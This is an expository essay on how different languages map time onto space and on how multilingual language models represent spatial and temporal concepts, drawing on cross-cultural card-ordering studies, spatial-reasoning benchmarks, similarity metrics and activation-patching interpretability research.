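Speakers of Kuuk Thaayorre in Pormpuraaw, an Aboriginal community in northern Australia, use compass directions even for objects on a table. They would say that a cup is south-east of a plate. Futility Closet's *Time and Talk* (2018) recounts how the psychologist Lera Boroditsky and the linguist Alice Gaby gave them shuffled sets of cards that showed a man ageing, a crocodile growing or someone eating a banana, and asked them to lay each set on the ground in order.

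Boroditsky and Gaby (2010), in *Remembrances of Times East*, found that people in Pormpuraaw laid out cards showing a sequence of events from east to west, from earliest to latest. Participants who faced south placed the cards from left to right, and those who faced north placed them from right to left. When they faced east, the row ran towards the body, and when they faced west, it ran away from it. The direction of the row relative to the participant's body changed, but its compass direction stayed the same.

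Science News' *Aboriginal time runs east to west* gives the sun's daily path as a likely source of the direction. Metaphor is less likely, because Kuuk Thaayorre speakers do not actively use spatial metaphors for time. Their language may still have contributed, because its speakers usually locate things by compass direction. A comparison within Pormpuraaw supports this. Ethnic Thaayorre who speak both Kuuk Thaayorre and English represent time from east to west, whereas those who speak only English represent it in line with English spatial language. Both groups share the same sun and land, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the rotation studies, though the groups could still differ in age, schooling or attachment to tradition.

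Rafael Núñez and colleagues (2012) found that Yupno speakers in the mountains of Papua New Guinea pointed downhill when they talked about the past and uphill when they talked about the future, whichever way they were facing. Because the gestures followed the terrain of the valley, the directions for past and future were not exactly opposite.

Members of the same community do not always arrange time in the same way. The Mianmin, also of Papua New Guinea, base their spatial terms on two rivers and the surrounding land. *Spatialization of time in Mian* (2012) describes a card-ordering task in which some of them arranged time relative to their own bodies, either from left to right or towards themselves. Others used the landscape and arranged time roughly along an east-west line, some from east to west and some from west to east. The sun's path may have suggested this line, but it does not explain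 why some people ordered time from west to east. People with more schooling were more likely to order the cards from left to right.

Speakers of Yucatec Maya, in Mexico, also prefer absolute directions when they talk and gesture about space, but Le Guen and Pool Balam (2012), in *No Metaphorical Timeline in Gesture and Cognition Among Yucatec Mayas*, found no timeline like that of Pormpuraaw. Speakers pointed nearby for the current time and far away for remote times, using the same gesture for the remote past and the remote future.

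Yucatec Maya speakers do use the sun to tell the time of day. Pointing 45 degrees above the eastern horizon means about ten in the morning, and pointing straight up means midday. They can also point below the ground, to where the sun would be at four in the morning. So they have an absolute spatial frame and a daily line across the sky from east to west, but they do not extend that line to yesterday and tomorrow. The sun and an absolute frame may both have helped to produce the Pormpuraaw timeline, but together they do not always produce one.

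Le Guen and Pool Balam suggest that the absolute frame inhibits a timeline in Yucatec Maya. The Pormpuraaw results make that doubtful as a general rule. Le Guen and Pool Balam's other explanation is that Yucatec Mayas think of time as cyclic. Almost everyone they consulted knew the day of their birth, but most didn't know the year.

Yucatec Maya speakers can order events without placing them on a line. The language has no words equivalent to "before" and "after", so speakers describe events in the order they happen and mention when each is complete. "Wash your hands before and after eating" becomes an instruction to wash your hands, eat when that is done, and wash them again when the meal is done. People also count off a sequence of events on their fingers, starting with the little finger. The results of an event-ordering experiment supported a view of time without line or direction only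 "to some extent", in Le Guen and Pool Balam's words.

So if a language model has one representation of sequence time for all its languages, that representation may include the order of events without placing them along a line in space.

### Which frame models use

In *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models that process both images and text, with the camera's position taking the place of the viewer's. They rendered scenes in which a ball circled another object, such as a car, in steps of ten degrees, and asked questions such as whether the ball was to the left of the car. Some questions specified the viewpoint of the camera, the car or a person in the scene, and others left it open. They omitted the absolute frame because it causes little ambiguity, so their test, COMFORT, gives no information about languages such as Guugu Yimithirr.

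When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, most models answering in English used the camera's, as English speakers usually do. Their accuracy was close to chance when the question specified the car's or the other person's viewpoint.

Languages differ even within the relative frame. *Turn around to have a look?* (Beller, Singmann and colleagues, 2015) explains that a viewer can project a frame onto an object by reflection, rotation or translation. When looking at a blue ball, English speakers typically reflect the frame, treating the near side of the ball as its front and keeping their own left and right. Tamil speakers typically rotate the frame, as if the ball were a person facing them, so the near side is the front but left and right swap. Hausa speakers typically translate the frame, as if the ball faced the same way as they do, so the far side is the front. A red ball between the viewer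 and the blue ball is therefore "in front of" the blue ball for a typical English speaker and "behind" it for a typical Hausa speaker.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked one model, GPT-4o, machine-translated questions in 109 languages. They measured how far its answers departed from each convention, so lower numbers mean a closer fit.

| Language of the question | Reflection | Rotation | Translation | Speakers' usual convention |
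|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.8 | 57.3 | 53.7 | Reflection |
| Tamil | 40.4 | 55.2 | 51.1 | Rotation |
| Hausa | 41.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | Translation |

GPT-4o followed the English convention in all three. If this behaviour comes from a spatial geometry that the languages share, English has shaped that geometry in ways that are wrong for the others. But the test measured only answers, which could also come from a habit the model learned in English and applies to languages it knows poorly. Hausa speakers themselves sometimes use the English-like reading, and GPT-4o is well behind current models.

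Models do better at learning which spatial word a language uses for a scene. *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets* (2026) compared a model's labels for simple pictures of spatial relations with labels from human speakers. In one set of 21 languages, the model's average score exceeded 0.8 for 12, and the lowest scores were for French and Hindi. French is abundant in training text, so scarce data probably doesn't explain all the errors. A model that knows the right word can also still use the wrong frame. For example, it can know the Tamil word for "left" but apply it from an English speaker's viewpoint.

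Some newer systems still have difficulty with viewpoints other than the camera's. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) reports that when researchers withheld the images from one small model, Qwen2.5VL-7B, its performance fell by 14.8 per cent on questions asked from the camera's viewpoint but rose by 1.1 per cent on questions asked from another viewpoint. The model had apparently got nothing useful from the images when answering the second kind of question.

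Models fail in a similar way when given only text. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, described rooms in eight languages to 13 models. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89 per cent of questions about single objects but only 26 per cent of those that required changing viewpoint. The drop occurred in every language for every model that could reliably answer the single-object questions. However, native speakers who read the same descriptions and could not take notes got none of the viewpoint questions right in any language. Only a few people took part per language, but their scores suggest that these questions are hard for anyone who cannot draw a sketch.

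The models' results fell into three language groups: English, German and Spanish; Chinese, Japanese and Korean; and Arabic and Thai. Pan and colleagues attribute the groups to script and to the amount of training text. But they also classify the first group as using a relative frame of reference and the second as using an intrinsic one, so either script or frame could explain the split between those two groups. Frame does not explain the third group, because they classify Arabic as absolute and Thai as mixed. Their classification is also doubtful, because it lists Japanese as intrinsic, while Bohnemeyer and Levinson class Japanese speakers with Dutch and English speakers as users of the relative frame.

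Larger models have quickly improved at reasoning about compass directions. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, asked 28 models 5,760 questions in English, such as where the lake is for someone walking along its eastern shore. The best score rose from 0.60 to 0.92 in about a year, while random guessing would score 0.125. Some models' accuracy still depended on whether the person was walking or unicycling, which doesn't affect the answer.

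### Similar answers from different features

Researchers have to look at a model's hidden states to find out whether it processes space the same way in different languages. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for English, Chinese and Arabic in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*. They wrote three kinds of multiple-choice problem. In the first, the model had to combine relations, such as "B is left of A" and "C is behind B". In the second, it started facing one of the four compass directions, followed instructions to turn left, right or around, and gave its final heading. In the third, it tracked a position through moves, reflections and rotations. The models had to reply with one letter and could not write out their reasoning.

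An and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the relevant relation, heading or position from the hidden states. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Guessing would be expected to get 25 per cent correct.

| Problem | Measure | English | Chinese | Arabic |
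|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | Correct answers | 49.0% | 47.5% | 31.0% |
| Relations | Probe R² | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Heading | Correct answers | 28.0% | 28.0% | 26.0% |
| Heading | Probe R² | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Position | Correct answers | 62.0% | 52.5% | 57.5% |
| Position | Probe R² | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The heading problem requires converting from the relative frame to the absolute one, which the model could not do in any language. For relations and positions, the probes worked best at layer 19 or 20 in all three languages, which suggests that the model handles them at a similar stage in each. The probes recovered position from the hidden states best in Chinese, even though the model answered the fewest position questions correctly in that language.

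An and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the model relied on this information. They changed one step in a position problem, for example from "move left" to "move right", and copied hidden states from the changed run into the original one. The model's answers shifted towards the changed problem's answer. Patching had the strongest effect at layers 14 to 18 and little effect at the final layers.

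An and colleagues compared the languages using features from sparse autoencoders. The languages shared some top features when these were ranked by how often they were active, but the overlap was much smaller when they were ranked by how much they contributed to the answer. They call this **mechanistic degeneracy**, meaning that different internal pathways lead to similar behaviour. If they are right, a model can give equally good answers in English and Chinese without computing them in the same way, so matching scores are weak evidence for a shared geometry.

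The evidence for separate pathways is limited. An and colleagues give no figure for the overlap between languages. They report training data and reconstruction scores for the autoencoders language by language, which suggests that each language had its own dictionary of features. Two dictionaries can divide up the same hidden states differently, so some of the mismatch could come from the method. Their patching experiments swapped states between two versions of a problem, but did not test whether a position computed from a Chinese problem could replace one from an English problem.

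## What it would mean for two languages to share one geometry

A successful swap of hidden states between Chinese and English problems would be strong evidence that a model handles the two languages alike. Researchers often say that languages share a geometry on weaker grounds than that. They may mean any of five things, listed here from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. Each concept has the same nearest neighbours in both languages.
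2. The distances between concepts come in the same order, from the closest pair to the farthest.
3. The concepts form the same shape, apart from a rotation or reflection.
4. Each concept has the same coordinates.
5. A hidden state from one language can replace the matching state from the other, with the right effect on what the model does next.

If concepts have exactly the same coordinates in two languages, they also form the same shape, and if they form exactly the same shape, the distances between them have the same order and each concept has the same neighbours. These implications don't hold for partial matches. For example, two languages can have a moderate score for the order of their distances without having a single nearest neighbour in common.

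### Four concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a model's hidden states contain only two numbers, and "front" is at (1, 0) and "back" at (−1, 0) in both of its languages. In an English-like language, "future" is at (0.6, 0.8) and "past" at (−0.6, −0.8). In an Aymara-like language, "future" is at (−0.6, 0.8) and "past" at (0.6, −0.8).

The second number is the same in both languages and separates later from earlier. The first number has opposite signs in the two languages, which puts the future on the same side as "front" in the English-like language and "back" in the Aymara-like one.

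Pythagoras' theorem gives the distances. The distance from "front" to "future" is √(0.4² + 0.8²), or about 0.89, in the English-like language, and √(1.6² + 0.8²), or about 1.79, in the Aymara-like one. The table ranks pairs from closest to farthest, starting at 1, and tied pairs share the average of their ranks.

| Pair | English-like distance | Rank | Aymara-like distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
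| Past–future | 2.00 | 5.5 | 2.00 | 5.5 |
| Front–back | 2.00 | 5.5 | 2.00 | 5.5 |
| Front–future | 0.89 | 1.5 | 1.79 | 3.5 |
| Back–past | 0.89 | 1.5 | 1.79 | 3.5 |
| Front–past | 1.79 | 3.5 | 0.89 | 1.5 |
| Back–future | 1.79 | 3.5 | 0.89 | 1.5 |

### Neighbours and the order of distances

**Neighbourhood overlap** is the share of each concept's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both languages, averaged over all concepts. With k = 1, the overlap in the example is zero, because no concept has the same nearest neighbour in both languages. Unrelated spaces would score higher on average. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that their average overlap is k/(n − 1) for n concepts, which is one third for the four concepts here.

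High overlap shows that two languages form the same small groups, such as the days of the week, but not that the groups are arranged in the same way. Low overlap shows that the groups differ, though a tiny movement can change which concept is nearest when several are almost equally close.

**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) uses all the distances. A researcher lists the distance between every pair of concepts in each language, which gives n(n − 1)/2 numbers per language, and then correlates the ranks of the two lists:

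RSA = Σ(r − m)(s − m) / √(Σ(r − m)² × Σ(s − m)²)

Here r and s are a pair's ranks in the two languages, m is the average rank, and Σ means a sum over all pairs. A score of 1 means the pairs are in the same order in both languages, and unrelated spaces score about 0. In the example, m is 3.5, the top of the fraction is 8 and the bottom is 16, so RSA is 0.5. That entire score comes from the past–future and front–back pairs, whose ranks are the same in both languages.

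A high RSA score shows that concept pairs, ranked by distance, fall in a similar order in both languages, even if some distances are shorter in one language and others are longer. A low score shows that the relations between concepts differ, but not which ones.

Published RSA scores vary widely. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 4,146 image descriptions and reports averages of about 0.75 in one model and 0.77 in another, across all pairs of eleven languages. Wang and colleagues compared 81 languages in two older models, using 196 basic words without context, and obtained averages of about 0.09 and 0.07. Because the models and items differed, neither study's scores measure how much geometry languages share in general.

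The choice of items alone can decide a result. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested this with vowels, because phoneticians can measure from sound how a language's vowels are arranged. They compared how well trained speech models and simple spectral measurements capture that arrangement. In English, the models' advantage was 0.0545 on the RSA scale, but two analysts who each chose five vowel categories at random would get answers that differed by 0.146 on average. Changing the distance formula was also enough to scramble the rankings of languages. Vowels are not concepts, but a researcher comparing time words also has to choose items and a distance formula.

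### Shape and coordinates

**Procrustes alignment** looks for the rotation or reflection that brings one language's points as close as possible to the other's. If X and Y contain the coordinates of the same concepts in two languages, one concept per row, the task is to find the W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I.

The first expression adds up the squared gaps between matching points. The condition on W allows it to rotate or flip the space but not stretch it, so distances and angles within a language stay the same. Researchers often subtract each language's average position first, so that a uniform shift does not count as a difference. In the example, both averages are already zero.

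Before any rotation, "front" and "back" match exactly and the two time concepts are each 1.2 away from their counterparts, so the squared distances sum to 2.88. The best W turns the English-like points about 37 degrees anticlockwise. Every point is then about 0.63 from its counterpart, and the sum falls to 1.6. No rotation or reflection gives a smaller sum, so the two languages' points do not have the same shape.

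Without the labels, however, the shapes would be identical. A left-right reflection of the English-like points puts "future" on "future" and "past" on "past", but it also puts "front" on "back". Procrustes alignment avoids this mistake because the researcher must know beforehand which items correspond (*Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, 2018).

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) show that models can represent sentences in much the same shape but in different coordinates. They took nine small models, each trained on a different language with its own vocabulary, and gave every pair of models about 5,000 sentences and their translations. For each pair, they fitted a single rotation from one model's coordinates to the other's, using 80 per cent of the sentences. They then checked whether each remaining sentence's nearest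 neighbour in the other model was its translation. This was true for 0.2 per cent of sentences in the original coordinates and 88.7 per cent after the rotation.

The first figure is unsurprising, because nothing makes separately trained models use the same axes. The second shows that the shapes are similar but not identical, since the rotation reduced the average squared error from 2.258 to 0.689. A map that could also stretch the space reduced the error to 0.439, but it found the right translation only 81.4 per cent of the time.

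In a single multilingual model, all languages use the same axes, so it makes sense to ask whether a concept has the same coordinates in each. Exactly equal coordinates would mean that the state contains no trace of its language. Mathewson's results make that unlikely, because the language shift accounted for a quarter of the variation between states. A more realistic claim is that the coordinates agree once the researcher subtracts each language's average. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a method that allows for more difference by subtracting the averages and then rotating the other language's states onto the English ones.

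If the model's English and Aymara representations differ only by a shift, a researcher can compute a "later" direction from English sentences and use it unchanged in Aymara. A rotation could make that direction represent something else in Aymara, even though the two shapes are the same.

### States that can be swapped

The measures so far describe where states lie but don't show whether the model's later layers treat them alike. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) make this objection to similarity scores and probes in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They instead use activation patching, copying the state for a word from a prompt in one language into a prompt in another. If the states are interchangeable, the model should answer with the copied concept in the second prompt's language.

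Two states with identical coordinates are interchangeable because the later layers receive the same numbers. States that are far apart can also be interchangeable if their differences don't affect the model's output, while states that are close together may not be if they differ along a direction that does affect it. A similarity score therefore cannot replace the swap. Zhou and colleagues also swapped states between separate models, and English states affected the other model's answers in the right way only after rotation.

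Whether a swap succeeds depends on whether the researcher then asks the model about the order of events or about the spatial metaphor. Suppose someone copies the English-like "future", at (0.6, 0.8), into an Aymara-like sentence. A layer that uses only the second number will correctly treat the event as later than now. A layer that uses the first number will place the event in front, and the model may choose the word for "front" where an Aymara speaker would choose the word for "behind".

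If the model output "behind" after the swap, that would mean the copied state did not fix the spatial direction and the model added the Aymara mapping afterwards. A swap that produces nonsense is harder to interpret, because the concepts may differ, or the copied state may carry a language shift that does not fit the rest of the sentence.

### Relations between time concepts, and between time and space

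In the example, the distance between "past" and "future" is 2 in both languages, so a study of those two words alone would find a perfect match on neighbours, distances and shape, even though the metaphor is reversed. Adding "yesterday", the months or a list of dates may not help, because reversing the metaphor can leave every **time-time relation** unchanged. The reversal changes the **time-space relations**, such as the distance from "future" to "front", so a study that compares only dates or time words cannot detect it.

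Human communities seem to differ in much the same way, sharing the order of events but not its direction in space. So a model that had learned the Aymara mapping perfectly might still arrange Aymara time words just as it arranges English ones.

A researcher can detect the reversal by comparing the direction from "past" to "future" with the direction from "back" to "front". The cosine of the angle between them is 0.6 in the English-like language and −0.6 in the Aymara-like one. In a real model, opposite signs would support a shared core with language-specific attachments. Positive values in both languages would suggest that the English mapping had spread to Aymara. Values near zero in both would suggest that the model's concept of time has no link to front and back.

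Some evidence suggests that languages differ most in relations of this kind. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, trained a separate word model on the Wikipedia of each of 35 languages and sorted the words into clusters, such as foods or body parts. They correlated the distances between words across languages. The correlation was on average 0.038 higher for words in the same cluster than for words in different clusters. The difference was 0.058 in English essays written by native speakers of the same languages.

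These differences were small but grew as the clusters became finer. Lewis and colleagues did not examine time separately, and their models gave each word the same point in every context. Still, a metaphor links one domain to another, so the greater variation between clusters is what one would expect if languages differ in their metaphors.

A large comparison can easily miss a reversed metaphor, as the study by Wang and colleagues shows. Their word list includes "year", "night", "near", "left" and, as a body part, "back", but not "front", "past" or "future", and Aymara is not among the 81 languages. They also compared four domains separately, with "year" in one, "left" in another and "back" in a third, so those comparisons contained no time-space relations of this kind. Their comparison of the full list did contain such relations, but its 196 concepts form 19,110 pairs. If the list had included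 the four concepts of the example, reversing the metaphor would have changed the distances of only four pairs. The overall score could therefore be close to 1 even if the metaphor were completely reversed.

### How a study can go wrong

In many dimensions, a rotation can align two small sets of points almost perfectly even if the sets are unrelated. Random points in a thousand dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart, so any dozen of them form nearly the same shape as any other dozen. The names of the twelve months are a small enough set for this to happen. Gröger and colleagues confirm that chance scores on measures of this type rise as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of items.

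The rotation should be tested on concepts that were not used to fit it, including spatial ones. In the example, a rotation of about 74 degrees and a left-right reflection both match the two time words exactly. But the rotation maps "front" to (0.28, 0.96), while the reflection maps it to "back", so the fit on time words does not determine how space and time are related.

Another drawback of dates is that a multilingual model normally uses the same tokens for "1990" in an English and an Aymara sentence. Both sentences therefore start with the same embeddings for the date, which guarantees some agreement before the first layer. Dumas and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by comparing only answers that shared no first token.

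Shared tokens can also mislead within one language. The Aymara phrase for last year, for example, contains the word for "front". Words that mean "yesterday" and "tomorrow" without naming a direction make a better test, as in Fuhrman and colleagues' pointing task.

Averaging over layers can hide a difference that exists in only some of them. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained, the effect of a second language on English concepts was small at the input, largest in the middle layers and smaller again near the end. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* reports an average over layers for each language, along with the standard deviation, which at least shows how much the layers vary. For English and Hindi in one model, the average was 0.65 and the standard deviation was 0.07.

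Choosing the best-scoring layer causes the opposite error, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. Khaous and Wisniewski calculated that this choice accounted for 46 per cent of the margin by which deep speech models beat simpler baselines. It is safer to give the score for every layer, or to choose the layer on one set of items and test it on another.

Translated test items are especially risky in research on metaphor. Lewis and colleagues used machine translation to match their Wikipedia words, which is partly why they repeated the analysis on essays that needed no translation. A literal translator might turn "the years ahead" into an Aymara phrase that puts the future in front. The test would then contain the English mapping, and a model that processed it accurately would seem to lack the Aymara one.

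Idiomatic translations can also mislead, because they pair the English word "ahead" with an Aymara word for "behind". A rotation fitted on many such phrases could map front onto back and remove the difference the study was meant to detect. Researchers can avoid both problems by fitting the rotation on sentences without spatial metaphors for time, then testing it on sentences that Aymara speakers wrote themselves.

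## How language models carry a concept from one language to another

Swapping hidden states between languages is the strictest test of a shared geometry, and researchers have run it on several multilingual models. Most of them used single words, so their results concern concepts such as BOOK and MILL rather than NEXT YEAR. (Capitals indicate a concept rather than the word for it in any language.) But the experiments show where in a model the representations of different languages converge and where they diverge again.

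A common account has three stages. The early layers map words of the input language to concepts shared across languages, the middle layers work with these concepts, and the last layers turn the result into words of the output language. If a French prompt asks for the opposite of *petit*, the model would go from *petit* to SMALL, then to LARGE, and then to *grand*.

### Layer by layer

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for these stages in small models that they trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English in the training text from 20 to 90 per cent. Like a sparse autoencoder, a cross-layer transcoder describes a model's computation as a few active features. It also links each feature to the later layers it influences, so researchers can trace a path from input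 to output.

For each feature, the researchers counted how often it was active in each language. If p is the share of the feature's activity that falls in one language, its multilingual score is

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over the five languages and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, and one that responds equally often to all five languages scores 1. In the models with 12 layers, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The share of English in the training text did not change this pattern. Models with only four layers did not show it, so a model may need a certain depth or size to develop the three stages.

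The first stage takes longer in some languages. The software that cuts text into tokens often split Arabic words into small fragments, and the model took until the third layer to reassemble them. In the last layers, the researchers found a small set of features for each language that were active on at least half of its tokens. When they switched off one language's set and switched on another's, the second language's word rose sharply in the model's ranking of possible next words, though it usually took further adjustments to reach first place. These features therefore help choose the output language, as the account predicts.

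The middle-layer scores are weaker evidence because they show only that a feature responds to several languages, not that the rest of the model can use a concept from one language in another.

### Putting a book in place of a lemon

Dumas and colleagues tested that directly in Llama 2 7B, an older model with 32 layers. Each prompt contained five words with their translations, followed by a sixth word for the model to translate. In one prompt, the sixth word was "book", to be translated from German into Italian. In another, it was "lemon", to be translated from French into Chinese. At one layer, the researchers replaced the hidden state of the lemon prompt's last token with that of the book prompt's last token.

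| Layer of the swap | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

A swap in the early layers changed nothing, because the last token's state did not yet contain anything specific to the translation. From layer 12, the state contained the output language, Italian, but not the word, so the model still took "lemon" from the rest of the prompt. The state contained the word as well only in the later layers, which means the model determined the output language first.

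This result fits a shared concept of a book, but it also fits a model that has one concept of a German *Buch* and a separate procedure for turning it into Italian. To tell these apart, Dumas and colleagues moved the swap to the last token of the word being translated, and replaced its state at a chosen layer and all later ones. They also stopped using a single book prompt. They collected states from five prompts with different input and output languages, such as German to Italian and Dutch to Finnish, and averaged them. If each state is the sum of a concept and a language, the average is

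BOOK + the average of the language parts,

and the concept survives. If the model has a different concept of a book for each language, the average should be a muddle that it cannot translate.

Given the averaged state, the model wrote the Chinese word for "book" and gave it a higher probability than when the state came from one prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not raise the probability, so the benefit came from mixing languages. Several other models showed the same benefit. Dumas and colleagues also placed the averaged states in a prompt that asked for a definition. The model's definitions were about as close to dictionary ones as those it wrote when asked about the word directly, or slightly closer.

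### When the shared space forms

Dumas and colleagues examined finished models. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, copies of the model saved at different points in training. EuroLLM's training text is mostly in European languages.

In the researchers' illustration, the model has to translate *seelik*, the Estonian word for "skirt", into French. The researchers replace the state for *seelik* with an average of states for MILL from two other prompts, one translating Spanish to English and the other Polish to Russian. The model then writes *moulin*, French for "mill", although neither of those prompts used French or Estonian.

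The full experiment compared four settings, using 256 pairs of concepts drawn from 398 nouns. The model answered in English, Russian or Chinese. An answer counted as correct only if the whole word was right, since words such as "organ" and "organizer" can share a first token.

| Setting | Where the state for the new concept comes from |
|---|---|
| Other languages | An average over many language pairs, leaving out English and both languages of the target prompt |
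| English only | A prompt in which the model copies an English word |
| Same pair | A prompt with the same two languages as the target prompt |
| No swap | Nowhere; the model simply translates the new concept |

For most target prompts, swapping in states averaged over other languages worked as well as simple translation or better throughout training. Swapping in states from the same pair of languages worked no better than simple translation, and sometimes worse. So swapping a state does not by itself make the task easier, which agrees with Dumas and colleagues' control.

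The English-only setting helps test whether the shared space arises when a model first builds a separate set of concepts for each language, starting with English, and later merges them. If so, English states should have worked well long before the average of the other languages did. English states led at first when the answer was also in English, but the average was not far behind. For answers in Russian and Chinese, English states were level with the average or worse.

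Körner and colleagues conclude that separate spaces do not strongly precede the shared one. However, the earliest checkpoint came after about 48 billion tokens of training. That is little more than 1 per cent of EuroLLM's total, but it is still a lot of text, and separate spaces could have formed and merged before then. They also tested Apertus 8B, a model trained on 1,811 languages, but its first available checkpoint came even later, after 210 billion tokens, when swapping already worked.

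### What a language's share of the training text changes

English made up half of EuroLLM's training text for most of the run. French and Spanish made up about 6 per cent each, Chinese 3 to 4 per cent, Russian and Polish 2 to 3 per cent, and Estonian and Finnish about 1 per cent. Welsh, Swahili and Cantonese were absent. Without any swap, the model translated better between languages with more training text. It largely failed with Welsh and Swahili but did well with Cantonese, probably because Cantonese resembles Mandarin.

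The swap separates a model's difficulty in understanding a language from its difficulty in producing it. Because the swap supplies the concept directly in the middle layers, the model no longer has to derive it from the input word. The input language then mattered much less, as the three-stage account predicts, although results with Swahili input still fluctuated. The output language still mattered, with swapping improving accuracy most for English, less for Chinese and least for Russian, in line with their shares of the text.

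Körner and colleagues take this as a sign that languages with more text are better aligned with the shared space. Grammar may explain part of the difference between Russian and Chinese. Russian nouns change their endings, and a larger share of the Russian errors were correct words in the wrong grammatical form.

EuroLLM improved in languages with little training text during the last tenth of its training. Until then, most of its translated texts had paired another language with English, and in this last phase they paired many languages with one another. This may have helped to align the weaker languages. But the developers also raised the share of books, encyclopedia articles and other high-quality text from 9 to about 34 per cent in this phase, so the translated texts may not explain all of the improvement.

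OLMo-2 7B is an extreme case because it was supposed to learn only English but picked up other languages by accident. Swapping averaged states worked in this model too, and worked better as training went on. States from English prompts generally had a stronger effect, especially early in training. So a model can form some shared concepts from very little text in other languages, but English has a larger advantage when there is so little.

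### When a better score is not a better translation

Native speakers also read the model's answers and sorted the errors. In every setting they checked, the model was more often partly right than completely wrong. It might write "dress" for SKIRT or "drink" for LIQUOR. This suggests that the averaged state brings the model close to the right meaning even when it misses the exact word.

Some of the apparent gains were changes of behaviour. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without the swap, the model could answer "avocado" and be marked wrong because the answer list contained "attorney", which is the answer it gave after the swap. It also copied the French word *tour* into English, but wrote "tower" after the swap. The model had not become better at French. The average came from languages without these ambiguities, so the second meaning had disappeared from the state.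 The Spanish *mañana* likewise went from "morning" to "tomorrow".

These cases show that the averaging test can miss features a concept has in only one language. Averaging over many languages preserves the shared part of the concept but dilutes the peculiar part, which Mathewson's formula would leave in the remainder. If the model still writes the right word, the shared part is enough for translation, but the peculiar part may well exist and affect other tasks. An Aymara link between the future and the speaker's back would be one such feature, and averaging would weaken it just as it removed the avocado. To find such links, a researcher has to swap states from one language at a time.

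### Shared features and circuits

Another approach is to follow the features that produce an answer. For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, by now an old model, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active in each language. Together they activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

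Anthropic's researchers checked this by changing one part at a time. They took features for "synonym" from an English prompt and used them to replace the features for "opposite" in all three languages. Each time, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the right language. They could also replace SMALL with HOT, or one output language with another, and leave the rest of the computation in place. However, the synonym intervention needed the features at about six times their normal strength, so it is better evidence of what the features can do than of what they do in ordinary use.

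Larger models share a greater proportion of their features between languages. Anthropic reports that this proportion is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, so the features it misses could be either more or less language-specific than those it finds.

Research on grammar gives similar results across more languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each language, they trained probes to detect properties such as plural number, gender and tense, then identified the 32 sparse features that most influenced each probe. Pairs of languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages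 that mark gender.

The probes depended on the shared features. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the probes' accuracy in Llama fell to 61 per cent, which is near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent. Changing a single feature while the model was translating often turned a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, without affecting other grammatical properties. For some properties a single feature was not enough, and some interventions produced nonsense.

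By contrast, the features behind the spatial answers in An and colleagues' study overlapped little between languages. The methods may account for some of the disagreement, because Brinkmann and colleagues used one dictionary of features for all languages in a given model rather than one per language, which makes shared features easier to detect. But their dictionary was built from mostly English text, so it may have lacked features specific to other languages, which would exaggerate the sharing. The tasks also differ, since recognising a plural is simpler than tracking a position through several moves.

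*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) measured feature sharing between whole sentences in the newer Gemma-3-27B. Karne divided the number of features that both sentences activate by the number that at least one activates. If each sentence activates 16 features and they share 9, the overlap is 9/23, or 0.39.

| Sentences compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| The same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic letters | 0.73 |
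| An English sentence and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| The same sentence in Serbian and Russian | 0.50 |
| An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share no words or letters, so their overlap must come largely from meaning. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, as the three-stage account would predict.

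A feature that researchers call "shared" may work less reliably in languages and scripts that the model has seen less often. Karne selected features that responded to the same sentence in English and Russian and whose automatically written labels described a topic or meaning. These features missed the Serbian version up to four times as often as they missed an English paraphrase. They also missed Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as Serbian in Latin letters, although the two versions differ only in spelling. The fourfold figure is an upper limit because Karne chose the features for responding to English and Russian, but that choice does not inflate the difference between the two alphabets.

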